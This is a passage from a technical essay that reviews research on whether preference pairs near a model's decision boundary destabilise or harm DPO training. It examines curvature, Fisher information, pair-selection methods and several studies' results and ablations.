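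Averaging over a batch lowers curvature as well as noise. The Hessian of a batch is the average of its pairs' Hessians. If the $\nabla m$ of 64 pairs are orthogonal, each pair adds boundary curvature only along its own direction, and averaging divides that curvature by 64. The curvature keeps its full size only if the pairs share a direction, and the small cosines that Cho and colleagues measured suggest that their directions overlap little.

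The run by Qu and colleagues gives a rough check on overshooting, which on the logistic curve would take a jump in margin of several units in a single step. Over the first 83 steps, $p(1-p)$ averaged 0.250 to three decimals. For small margins, $p(1-p)$ is about $\frac14-\frac{m^2}{16}$, so the batch-average margin typically stayed within about 0.09 of zero. Individual pairs may have moved further than the average, but the steps were very short compared with the jumps needed to overshoot.

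### What researchers have measured

Neural networks can cross the threshold without diverging. Kalra and colleagues describe how, in plain gradient descent, a learning rate that is too high makes the loss rise for a while, until training reaches a flatter region. Sharpness also tends to climb during training until it reaches the threshold and then hover around it, a pattern called the edge of stability. Kalra and colleagues found the same climb in language models of up to 7 billion parameters, during pre-training and the mid-training stage that follows. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, caution that there is no definitive proof that large language models follow the full pattern.

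Experiments by Rofin and colleagues suggest that sharpness can do harm without visible instability. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on example answers, using a range of learning rates. At equal training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. Models that were sharper before fine-tuning also forgot more, which they trace to the falling learning rate at the end of pre-training. However, this is the sharpness of the whole model, and it was present before the model saw any preference pairs.

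Cho and colleagues measured sharpness in preference training itself, comparing the final layers of models trained with three methods. It was 149.6 for DPO, 158.8 for SimPO and 145.1 for their own method, GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose margin collapses under a small change in the parameters. The differences are small and do not correspond to model quality. SimPO gave the sharpest model, yet it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, with all four base models they tested.

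Lowering the curvature may still help. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. When Cho and colleagues added it to SimPO, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 32.1 to 34.9, but the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, fell from 21.0 to 20.1. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* reports consistent gains for DPO from a version that needs less computation because it perturbs only the output layer. But the curvature it targets comes from the probabilities of individual words, not from $p(1-p)$, and a pair can have $p=0.5$ whether its next words are easy or hard for the model to predict.

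None of this measures whether undecided pairs make a step unstable. Kalra and colleagues' method could. It searches for the smallest learning rate at which the next step raises the loss, and usually needs only five or six loss evaluations. Using it to compare batches of undecided pairs with batches of confident pairs that have similar gradient norms would test the risk directly.

### The same curvature as information

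High curvature also has a benefit: it makes the minimum easier to locate. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that $p$ equals $q$, and consider estimating a pair's margin from repeated labels. Near a margin of zero, a change of 0.1 in the margin shifts the expected share of labels by 2.5 percentage points. Near a margin of 3, it shifts the share by less than half a point. The labels are noisier near zero, but the shift grows faster than the noise does. The sensitivity of the share to the margin is $p(1-p)$, and the variance of one label is also $p(1-p)$. The information in a label is the squared sensitivity divided by the variance,

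$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated margin is 0.20 at $p=0.5$ and 0.46 at $p=0.95$. Measuring the second margin as precisely as the first would take more than five times as many labels.

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. In a calibrated model, the information one label carries about the parameters is $p(1-p)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top$, the same Hessian term that peaks at the boundary. Qi and colleagues make a related argument with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is also highest at $p=0.5$.

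Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the idea to reward models. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total information in a set of comparisons is

$$\mathcal{I}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}$ approximates the uncertainty in the estimated weights. A D-optimal design picks the comparisons that make the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$ as large as possible, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights are likely to lie. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which says little about how good either player is.

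Pairs of near-identical responses have a $\Delta_i$ close to zero and add almost nothing to the total, so an optimal design doesn't simply consist of the pairs nearest the boundary.

The same curvature appears in guarantees about how many comparisons a reward model needs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the weights after $n$ comparisons is at most

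$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where directions count in proportion to how well the comparisons cover them. Zhu and colleagues assume that no response's feature vector is longer than $L$ and that the weight vector is no longer than $B$. No margin can then exceed $2LB$ in size, which puts a floor under the curvature:

$$p(1-p)\;\ge\;\kappa=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

The curvature floor $\kappa$ affects the bound through $C$, which grows as $1/\kappa$ in the worst case. Randomness in the labels tilts the loss by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and this shifts the minimum by roughly the tilt divided by the curvature. If margins can reach 5 instead of 2, $\kappa$ falls from 0.105 to 0.0066, and the same guarantee takes about 250 times as many comparisons. In this theory, the difficulty comes from pairs with low curvature, whose labels are so predictable that they barely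 constrain the weights.

An accurate reward estimate does not ensure a good language model. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a model trained to maximise the estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best achievable reward, however many comparisons are used, because the comparisons cover some responses too thinly. Lowering the reward estimates for poorly covered responses avoids the problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which derives a newer bound for choosing comparisons, leaves open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

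### Does choosing undecided pairs work?

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples annotators label. One common approach is to choose the pairs on which the reward model is least confident, according to the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Shen and colleagues compared this approach, which they call entropy sampling, with D-optimal designs and several other methods.

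Shen and colleagues used prompts from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they used a rule to select 125 to 1,000 comparisons from a pool of about 20,000, then trained a small reward model on everything labelled so far. A strong existing reward model labelled the comparisons in place of annotators. They checked how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

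The D-optimal rule, and a variant that takes earlier labels into account, performed better with fewer labels and varied less between runs. Entropy sampling did worse, which may be because its scoring rule contains $p$ but not $\Delta_i$, so it can select pairs that resemble each other. It improved the most when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This fits that explanation, since such responses are less likely to be similar, but they did not test it directly.

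Other selection rules use confidence differently or not at all. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) ignores $p$ and chooses pairs whose feature differences point in directions that earlier comparisons have covered poorly. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides the average return on an investment by the standard deviation of that return. Suppose the "return" is the length of a pair's DPO gradient and both labels are equally likely. The gradient's length is then either $(1-p)\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ or $p\lVert\nabla m\rVert$, depending on the label. On the boundary these lengths are equal, so the label changes only the direction of the update, and the ratio is highest.

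*ActiveUltraFeedback* instead introduces two methods that select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Shen and colleagues have a different aim: they want to measure a reward function precisely, and close comparisons help with that. A method that produces training pairs for a language model may do better with pairs whose labels are likely to be right.

### Signal and noise

The conflict between the two readings largely disappears once the labels come in. The previous section showed that one random label pushes the model along $\nabla m$ by $q-p$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, both in units of $\lVert\nabla m\rVert$. The ratio of the two is the signal-to-noise ratio of a single label. Averaging $n$ independent labels multiplies it by $\sqrt{n}$. For a model that is exactly undecided, the figures are:

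| True preference $q$ | Average push | Standard deviation | Ratio for one label | Labels needed for a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 396 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | no noise | 1 |

A pair with $q=0.55$ needs about 176 times as many labels as one with $q=0.9$ to reach the same ratio (the table rounds 2.25 labels up to 3). Since $p$ is one half in every row, the curvature in the margin is the same throughout, and each label's gradient has norm exactly $0.5\lVert\nabla m\rVert$. Ambiguous pairs are noisy because the gradients from opposing labels nearly cancel, leaving little signal.

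Fisher information does not capture this difference, because it measures how precisely the margin can be estimated, not how large the margin is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $q=0.55$ corresponds to a true margin of 0.20. With 396 labels, the estimate is very precise, with a standard error of 0.10, but the margin is only twice that. The labels do show that the two responses are nearly tied, which is useful for a reward model that should score them alike. This is much less useful in a DPO dataset with one label per pair, where labels can be averaged only across pairs, and only if many pairs test the same preference, such as one for shorter answers.

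The ratio can also be low far from the model's boundary, wherever $p$ is close to $q$. With $q=0.9$, it is 0.17 at $p=0.85$ and 2.67 at $p=0.1$. Knowing $p$ alone is therefore not enough to tell a useful pair from a useless one.

### The preference-variance study

Guo and colleagues approach the question through whole prompts. For each prompt $x$, they define the preference variance, PVar, as the variance of the model's preference probability over pairs of responses that it generates itself:

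$$\mathrm{PVar}[x]=\mathrm{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\sigma(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j))\big].$$

Swapping the two responses turns a probability $p$ into $1-p$, so the mean is always one half, and PVar measures how far the pairs typically lie from the boundary. It ranges from 0, when the model is undecided on every pair, to at most 0.25. Their main theorem limits the DPO gradient for a prompt:

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\rVert\;\le\;8\beta\,\lvert y\rvert\,\gamma\;\mathrm{PVar}[x]^{1/3}.$$

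Here $\lvert y\rvert$ is the maximum response length and $\gamma$ limits how sensitive the model's raw output scores are to changes in the parameters. Because the bound scales with the cube root of PVar, it halves only when PVar falls to an eighth of its value.

The proof splits the pairs at some distance $c$ from one half. Pairs within $c$ of it have weights close to one half, and the constant part of the weight cancels in the average, so they contribute at most $4\beta\lvert y\rvert\gamma\,c$. Pairs further out can each contribute more, but Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean, caps their share of the total at $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$. They therefore contribute at most $4\beta\lvert y\rvert\gamma\,\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$. Reducing $c$ lowers the first bound and raises the second. Their sum is smallest at $c=(2\,\mathrm{PVar})^{1/3}$, which gives the cube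 root and a constant of 7.56. Guo and colleagues round this up to 8.

The proof assumes that both responses come from the model and that no label decides which one is chosen, so in effect $q$ is one half everywhere. The cancellation depends on this assumption, which real training does not meet. With informative labels, the average gradient does not vanish near the boundary.

At the start of standard DPO, all implicit rewards are zero, so PVar is zero for every prompt and the theorem gives a gradient of zero. If that held for labelled pairs, DPO could never train the model.

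In their experiments, Guo and colleagues estimated PVar with an external reward model and five responses per prompt. A second theorem relates this estimate to the gradient, but its error term includes twice the largest difference between the reward model's scores and the implicit rewards. The implicit rewards are all zero when training starts, so if the reward model's scores for a prompt span two units, this term is at least 2. PVar never exceeds 0.25, so the bound then can't distinguish prompts with high PVar from those with low PVar, and the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

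Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two datasets, each time comparing the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest and a random half. For each prompt, the chosen response was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected response was the one it scored lowest. The high-PVar half matched or beat the random half on every measure. With Llama on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.9% for the high half, 39.3% for the random half and 38.6% for the low half. They report a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so single gaps of this size are weak evidence on their own, but the consistent direction suggests a real, modest advantage.

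Their most striking claim comes from UltraFeedback's original labels. (Guo and colleagues describe these as human annotations, but GPT-4 produced the dataset's ratings.) They trained Llama on the tenth of the prompts with the highest PVar and compared it with a model trained on the full dataset:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
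| None (starting model) | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| Top 10% of prompts by PVar | 37.0% | 34.3% | 30.3% |
| All prompts | 36.4% | 32.5% | 28.8% |

The gap between 37.0% and 36.4% is well within the standard error, and the other two gaps, at 1.8 and 1.5 points, are comparable to it. A tenth of the data did about as well as all of it. But the comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen tenth of the data, so we can't tell how much of this result comes from choosing prompts by PVar and how much from the dataset being larger than the model needed.

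These results also provide little evidence about pairs near the decision boundary of the model being trained. PVar was calculated from a separate reward model's scores, so the experiments favour prompts whose responses receive clearly different scores from that reward model. A DPO model can still start near its own decision boundary on every pair from those prompts.

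## Have unstable updates been traced to pairs near the boundary?

The third step of the claim requires that noise from undecided pairs remain after averaging over a mini-batch and visibly disturb training. Only measurements of real runs can show this. Wu and colleagues made the most direct attempt with SAGE (Stability-Aware Gradient Efficiency), a method that filters preference pairs during training to avoid unstable updates.

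### The pairs and the loss in SAGE

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 4,134 pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. In each pair, the chosen solution reaches the right answer and the rejected one does not. They took 1,659 pairs from an existing dataset, after removing repeated problems and pairs whose two final answers matched. For the other 2,475, they had a small reasoning model attempt further problems and used its wrong solutions as the rejected ones.

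Because the final answers can be checked, $q$ should be close to 1 for nearly every pair. A language-model judge that rated how clearly the chosen solution was better gave only 59 pairs the lowest rating. The dataset can therefore be used to test what happens when the model is undecided between two solutions, but not when annotators are undecided.

SAGE replaces the DPO loss with noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), which scores each response separately. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. With two responses and all the weight on the chosen one, the loss is

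$$-\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

(The printed formula computes the weights from the model's own implicit rewards. Taken literally, that would ignore the labels and give a zero gradient at the start, so the weights presumably follow the labels.)

Wu and colleagues describe NCA as having the structure of DPO, but when training starts and both rewards are zero, the same pair produces half the gradient. NCA's derivatives with respect to $r_w$ and $r_l$ are then $-\frac14$ and $\frac14$, while DPO's are $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$. NCA also stops raising the chosen response's reward once $r_w$ reaches 0.69, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens.

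The judge's ratings divide the dataset into 2,674 easy, 1,046 medium and 414 hard pairs. Training runs in stages, each with its own pool of pairs. The first pools are 90% easy and 10% medium, and the last are 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard. The current model scores the pairs in each pool, and SAGE trains on the highest-scoring share, which falls from 100% at the start to 40% at the end.

The rankings change considerably during training. In the current version of their paper, Wu and colleagues report a correlation below 0.5 between the rankings from an early and a late checkpoint. Some of this drift is unavoidable when the reference model is the starting model, because all implicit rewards then begin at zero and only length separates the pairs' scores, so an early ranking contains little information about confidence. The drift still means that a filter computed once, before training, would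 soon be out of date.

### What the score selects

For a single margin, as shown earlier, SAGE's score (the squared slope divided by the curvature) ranks pairs in the same order as the slope alone. The small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero does not change this. With $u = 1-p$ for the slope, the score and its derivative are

$$s=\frac{u^2}{u(1-u)+\varepsilon},\qquad \frac{ds}{du}=\frac{u^2+2\varepsilon u}{\big(u(1-u)+\varepsilon\big)^2}>0.$$

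The score always rises with $u$, and so does the loss, $-\log(1-u)$, so ranking pairs by this score is the same as ranking them by loss. (Gao and colleagues would discard the high-loss pairs that this ranking puts first.)

In training, SAGE adds one such ratio for each response and divides by $L$, the number of tokens in the pair. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{L}\left(e^{-r_w}+e^{r_l}\right).$$

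Now the division by curvature can change the order. The following pairs are illustrative and equally long, so the table leaves out $L$:

| Pair | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | Margin | Squared slopes only | Divided by curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.91 | 20.1 |
| B | −1.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 1.34 | 9.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| E | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.7 |

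Pair B, which the model clearly ranks wrongly, comes first on squared slopes alone. Dividing by the curvature moves A ahead of B, even though A has a margin of zero and so lies exactly on DPO's decision boundary. Both responses in A have become much less likely than under the reference model, and the score is very sensitive to the drop in the chosen response's likelihood.

Pairs with long solutions also need a higher loss to be selected, and a pair four times as long as another needs about four times the summed ratio. The curvature term changes how much length matters. For example, one pair might have a single margin of −3 and 16,000 tokens, and another a margin of zero and 4,000 tokens. The short pair, which is on the boundary, scores slightly higher on squared slope divided by length. With the curvature term, the long pair scores five times as high as the short one, because its score is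 no longer limited to 1 before the division by length.

SAGE's filter often keeps pairs near the boundary. C outranks E, and among pairs of similar length with both rewards near zero, those with smaller margins usually score higher. If the model ranks 70% of a pool correctly late in training, keeping the top 40% would retain most of the wrongly ranked pairs and many of those just on the correct side of the boundary. SAGE would mainly discard pairs the model has already learned.

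### Which pairs produce the spikes?

The earlier version of the SAGE paper supports its claim about stability with a plot of gradient norms for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The norm is high and spikes often under DPO, and is lower and smoother under SAGE from early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to removing high-curvature pairs.

A difference at the very beginning could come from the loss, since NCA starts with half of DPO's gradient, but not from filtering, because SAGE keeps every pair in its first pool. SAGE also starts mostly with easy pairs, and once it begins to filter, it favours short ones. Any of these could smooth the curve even without the curvature term.

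The current version adds a more direct test. A Hessian-vector product gives the curvature of the loss along a given direction in parameter space, without computing the whole Hessian. Wu and colleagues used these products to find the quarter of pairs with the highest curvature. They then compared those pairs with the ones SAGE retained, using batches of 16. Gradient spikes occurred in 21% of steps on the high-curvature pairs and 5% of steps on the retained pairs.

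This is good evidence that high curvature in the parameters and gradient spikes occur together. It doesn't show that the spikes come from pairs with $p$ near one half, because in DPO curvature and gradient size also grow with $\lVert\nabla m\rVert$. NCA treats each response separately, but both still grow with the size of the responses' gradients. Selecting pairs for high curvature therefore selects pairs with large gradients, regardless of the model's confidence.

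The effect could be large. If every pair had $p = 0.5$, and so the same confidence, but $\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ varied as much as Cho and colleagues measured on a Mistral model, the quarter with the highest curvature would have a median gradient norm about two and a half times that of the whole dataset. Dividing by length adds to the problem, because it makes the retained pairs shorter, and shorter responses tend to have smaller gradients.

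Wu and colleagues do not report the margins of the two groups, so we can't tell whether the high-curvature pairs were near the boundary. A better test would compare pairs with similar lengths and similar $\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ but different $p$. If pairs near the boundary still produced more spikes, low confidence would be a plausible cause.

### Results and ablations of SAGE

SAGE did produce better models. These are the average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks in the earlier version:

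| Model size | Before preference training | DPO, all pairs | DPO, random subset | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| 3 billion | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |

The random subset contains as many pairs as SAGE uses, so the advantage doesn't come from training on less data. However, a few problems can shift the averages, because two of the benchmarks are tiny. AIME24 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, but each counts as much as a benchmark with thousands. The largest model solved two more AIME24 problems and three more AMC23 problems when trained with SAGE than with full DPO. Those five problems account for nearly three quarters of SAGE's 2.4-point lead.

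The current version repeats the comparison with five random seeds to check whether the improvement was due to chance. SAGE averaged 37.3 against 36.1 for DPO, with a p-value of about 0.008, so the improvement is probably real, at least in that setting. It was measured for SAGE as a whole, which combines the filter with a different loss and a curriculum.

To separate the parts, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter run. The table gives the earlier version's results on four benchmarks, with the untrained model and the random DPO subset for comparison:

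| Variant | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva | Gaokao | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 73.7 | 54.6 | 16.9 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| DPO, random subset | 73.5 | 56.4 | 19.1 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| Full SAGE | 74.8 | 57.2 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| Without difficulty pools | 73.7 | 54.6 | 16.9 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Without scoring | 73.9 | 55.3 | 17.5 | 47.1 | 48.5 |
| Without the gradient term | 74.0 | 56.0 | 18.0 | 48.1 | 49.0 |
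| Without the curvature term | 73.8 | 55.4 | 17.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |

Removing the difficulty pools causes a larger drop than removing the curvature term on all four benchmarks, although Wu and colleagues write that removing the curvature term causes the largest drop. The four scores reported without the pools are identical to those of the model before preference training. Either the training had no measurable effect on any of the four benchmarks, or that row of results repeats the baseline by mistake.

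Removing the curvature term lowers performance by about two points on average. If this means dropping the score's denominator, it reorders the pairs as described above, weakening the preference for pairs with one very badly scored response and giving length more influence. The ablation suggests that this reordering matters. It can't show that SAGE works by keeping out undecided pairs, because the curvature term moves some zero-margin pairs up the ranking.

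The variant without the gradient term comes closer to testing that idea. If it ranks each response by $1/(p(1-p))$, it penalises every response near its own boundary and treats confident errors and confident successes alike. Its average is half a point above that of the variant with no scoring, but below that of the random DPO subset. A half-point difference in what appears to be a single run is weak evidence.

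### The dual-difficulty study

Li and colleagues measured how gradient noise varies across a preference dataset. They split the variance into the two parts derived earlier and linked each part to a kind of difficulty. They suggested that complex prompts make $\nabla m$ vary and that pairs of similar quality make the weight $1-p$ vary.

Prompt complexity is the variation in how surprising ten generated responses to a prompt are to a separate language model. Pairwise distinguishability (PD) is the absolute gap between the scores that GPT-4 gives the two responses in a pair, on a scale of 1 to 10. Because GPT-4 is an outside scorer, a pair can have low PD whatever its $p$.

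Li and colleagues trained a model with standard DPO on UltraFeedback for one epoch and divided the pairs into thirds on each measure. They report the variance of the gradient norm, in units of $10^{-4}$:

| Prompt complexity | Low PD | Middle PD | High PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| Middle | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.62 |
| High | 5.91 | 7.34 | 9.85 |

Prompt complexity affects the variance more than PD does. The variance is about three times as high for complex prompts as for simple ones, and 1.7 to 2.0 times as high at high PD as at low PD.

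"High PD" has two possible meanings. By the definition, it means a large gap in quality, and the table would then show that clear pairs are the noisiest, contrary to what Li and colleagues predict. But for their curriculum, they also give each pair a PD rank that runs the other way, from 1 for the clearest preferences to 3 for the most ambiguous. If the columns follow that rank, ambiguous pairs are the noisiest, as predicted.

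The second reading is more likely. Li and colleagues treat the table as confirmation of their theory, and describe the cell with high complexity and high PD as where the two sources of noise compound. In the appendix, they also write that complex prompts tend to have less distinguishable responses, and report a positive correlation of 0.12 between complexity and PD. These two findings fit together only if higher PD means more ambiguity. However, in the discussion just before the table, they use "high-PD samples" to mean clear pairs, and they don't state in the appendix which convention the table follows.

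Even the favourable reading does not support the explanation. If gradient norms vary as much as Cho and colleagues found, the weights alone could double the variance only if they had a standard deviation of at least 0.34 around an average of 0.5. Weights spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of only 0.29, so something other than the weights must also contribute.

A difference in average weight is one possible explanation. The model may learn clear pairs faster during the epoch, which lowers their weight. If clear pairs had an average weight of 0.35 and ambiguous pairs were still at 0.5, the ambiguous pairs would have twice the variance, even if all pairs within each group had the same weight. They would be noisier only because the model had not yet learned them.

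Curriculum ordering improved DPO's Arena-Hard scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback. Standard DPO scored 35.2. Ordering the pairs from clear to ambiguous raised this to 38.5, and ordering them by prompt complexity gave 35.9. The best fixed curriculum used both measures and scored 41.2, while a version that adjusted the order to the model's progress scored 41.8. A control with the same stages but a random order scored 34.5. All scores are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations of about one point or less.

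These curricula delay the ambiguous pairs but do not remove them, so the gains do not support filtering. Li and colleagues also replace the reference model with the current model once the current model has drifted far enough from it. This resets every implicit reward to zero and every $p$ to one half, which puts every pair back on the decision boundary. The random-order control uses the same rule and scored within one standard deviation of standard DPO. If that run had any resets, returning every pair to the boundary did no obvious damage.

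### The mix of margins in a batch

Instability can also depend on which pairs share a batch. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) trained models on the same preference data from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, grouped into batches in three ways. Low-variance batches contained pairs with similar margins, high-variance batches contained the widest possible range of margins, and random batches served as a control.

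High-variance batches gave a much steadier loss curve than low-variance ones and produced better models. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-controlled win rate against the original model was 49.7% with low-variance batches, 54.0% with random ones and 56.4% with high-variance ones. Across four models, the average difference between low- and high-variance batches was 4.6 points.

Every arm of this comparison contains the same close pairs, so the difference in stability must come from how pairs are grouped into batches, not from the presence of close ones. The variance of the margins in a dataset splits into variance within batches and variance between batch averages. Random batching already puts most of it within batches. With batches of 16, it leaves one sixteenth between them, and removing that remainder would raise the variance within batches by 6.7%. Ru and colleagues report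 increases of 7.0% to 8.1%, and their batch averages cluster tightly around zero. High-variance batching thus works like stratified sampling, making each batch resemble the whole dataset.

Ru and colleagues define the margin as the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, with no reference model, so it differs from the margin that determines $p$ in DPO. Its variance in random batches is around 20,000, a standard deviation of about 140. Differences this large probably come mainly from response length. The necklace pair would have a margin of −340 by this measure at the start of training, when its DPO margin is zero. One low-variance batch may therefore consist of pairs in which the chosen response is much longer, and the next of pairs in which it is much shorter. Such batches could push the model back and forth between long and short answers, although Ru and colleagues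 did not test this.

They also tried removing close pairs. Their filter discards pairs whose margin is negative and falls further during a trial run, and some of those whose margin stays small. (The printed formula for the second rule keeps small margins and drops large ones, but the filtering rate they report fits the rule described in words.) The filter raised the length-controlled win rate by an average of 2.8 points across the four models with random batches, but by only 0.9 with high-variance batches. High-variance batches therefore provided much of the benefit of filtering without discarding any pairs. Because the filter combines two rules, its gains can't be credited to removing small-margin pairs alone.

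### Too little gradient at the boundary

*Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of recommender systems, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Wu and colleagues. The model learns to rank an item that a user chose above several that the user did not, called negatives. Adding more negatives eventually made one common method, DMPO, worse. On a music dataset, the share of test cases in which it ranked the right item first rose from 62.2% with one negative to 63.3% with three, then fell to 58.5% with 15, even though the training loss kept falling.

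Hu and colleagues blame the neglect of negatives near the boundary. Easy negatives are far more numerous and dominate the gradient. During DMPO training, the share of negatives that the model found at least as likely as the chosen item rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. They call these negatives "boundary-critical", but the count includes even those the model found much more likely than the chosen item, which are far from the boundary.

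The DMPO loss makes this neglect worse. It averages the implicit rewards of all the negatives and puts the result into a single sigmoid, so every negative gets the same weight. Suppose the chosen item and one negative both have an implicit reward of zero, while 14 other negatives are at −5. The combined margin is 4.7 and the shared weight is 0.009, whereas the negative at zero would have a weight of 0.5 in an ordinary DPO pair. The 14 easy negatives reduce its weight by a factor of more than 50, and the averaging then divides it by another 15.

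Hu and colleagues propose a remedy, DynamicPO, which trains only on the negatives that the model ranks above the chosen item or, if there are none, on the group closest to the chosen item in likelihood. It also adjusts $\beta$ for each negative. With 15 negatives, DynamicPO raised accuracy from 58.5% to 66.6% on a music dataset and from 53.5% to 67.3% on a book dataset. The gain depends on the selection of negatives, since adjusting $\beta$ alone gave an accuracy of only 58.8% on the music dataset.

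S-DPO, a method with several negatives, does not have this problem. It improved steadily from 63.9% with one negative to 67.5% with 19, and DynamicPO added only 0.9 points to that. Hu and colleagues did not measure gradient spikes, and choosing among 20-odd items is a simpler task than writing an answer. But if training on undecided cases were generally destabilising, concentrating on them should have made these models worse.

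### Spikes and damage away from the boundary

Other researchers trace harmful updates to pairs with margins far from zero. *Margin Adaptive DPO* gives the clearest example of how a spike can arise. It multiplies the loss on each pair by $\sigma(ch)/\sigma(h)$, where $h$ is the pair's margin under a separate reward model, and $c$ is above 1 when that margin is small and below 1 when it is large. This strengthens the signal from close, correctly ranked pairs and weakens the signal from easy ones.

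This formula gives far too much weight to pairs that the reward model confidently misranks. At $h=-6$ and $c=0.5$, it multiplies the loss by 19, so the method switches to a multiplier of 1 below a negative cut-off. In a stress test with 30% of the labels flipped, up-weighting these misranked pairs caused the gradient spikes, while the gradients of plain DPO stayed bounded. Strengthening the signal from close pairs accounted for most of the method's improvement on a summarisation task.

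*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which concerns models that process both images and text, attributes the noise to pairs on the other side of the boundary. It argues that rejected responses that the model already assigns low probability still produce large and erratic gradients, and that DPO does not shrink them enough. DPO gives these gradients weights of 0.01 to 0.2, which correspond to $p$ from 0.99 down to 0.8. The resulting updates could still be noisy, but variance scales with the square of the weight, so at a weight of 0.2 the raw gradients would need more than six times the variance of those at the boundary to produce equally noisy updates.

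*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured a different kind of damage by tracking how response probabilities changed when a 410-million-parameter Pythia model was trained with DPO. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses widened by 14.5 log units, but the chosen response became less likely by 11.9 log units. Unrelated responses lost even more, while outputs that were already likely gained. The paper attributes this to updates that keep pushing down rejected responses that are already very improbable.

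Their method shrinks the rejected response's log-ratio in the loss once its typical token probability falls below about 0.1. With this change, the chosen response became 1.2 log units more likely, and the gap between the two responses still grew by 8.5. DPO-Shift, which adjusts the rejected term on the same schedule for all pairs, left the chosen response 10.6 log units less likely. This difference supports their view that the damage is local, though they did not test a version that shrinks the term according to the margin.

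A response's probability and its pair's margin can also vary independently. At the first step of standard DPO, every pair has a margin of zero, including those whose rejected response is already extremely improbable. A harmful update of the kind Mouiche and Bahi describe could therefore involve a pair on the boundary, but the rejected response's low probability would cause the harm.

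## Do models trained on close pairs turn out worse?

A noisy training run can still produce a good model, so the fourth step of the claim needs its own evidence that training on close pairs produces a worse model than training on the same number of other pairs. Several groups have compared finished models trained on different selections of pairs. Their results conflict, partly because they define close or difficult pairs differently.

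### Subsets with small rating gaps

The comparison by Pang and colleagues comes closest to this test. They divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each subset with DPO. The smaller the gaps, the lower the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, both raw and length-controlled (corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers).

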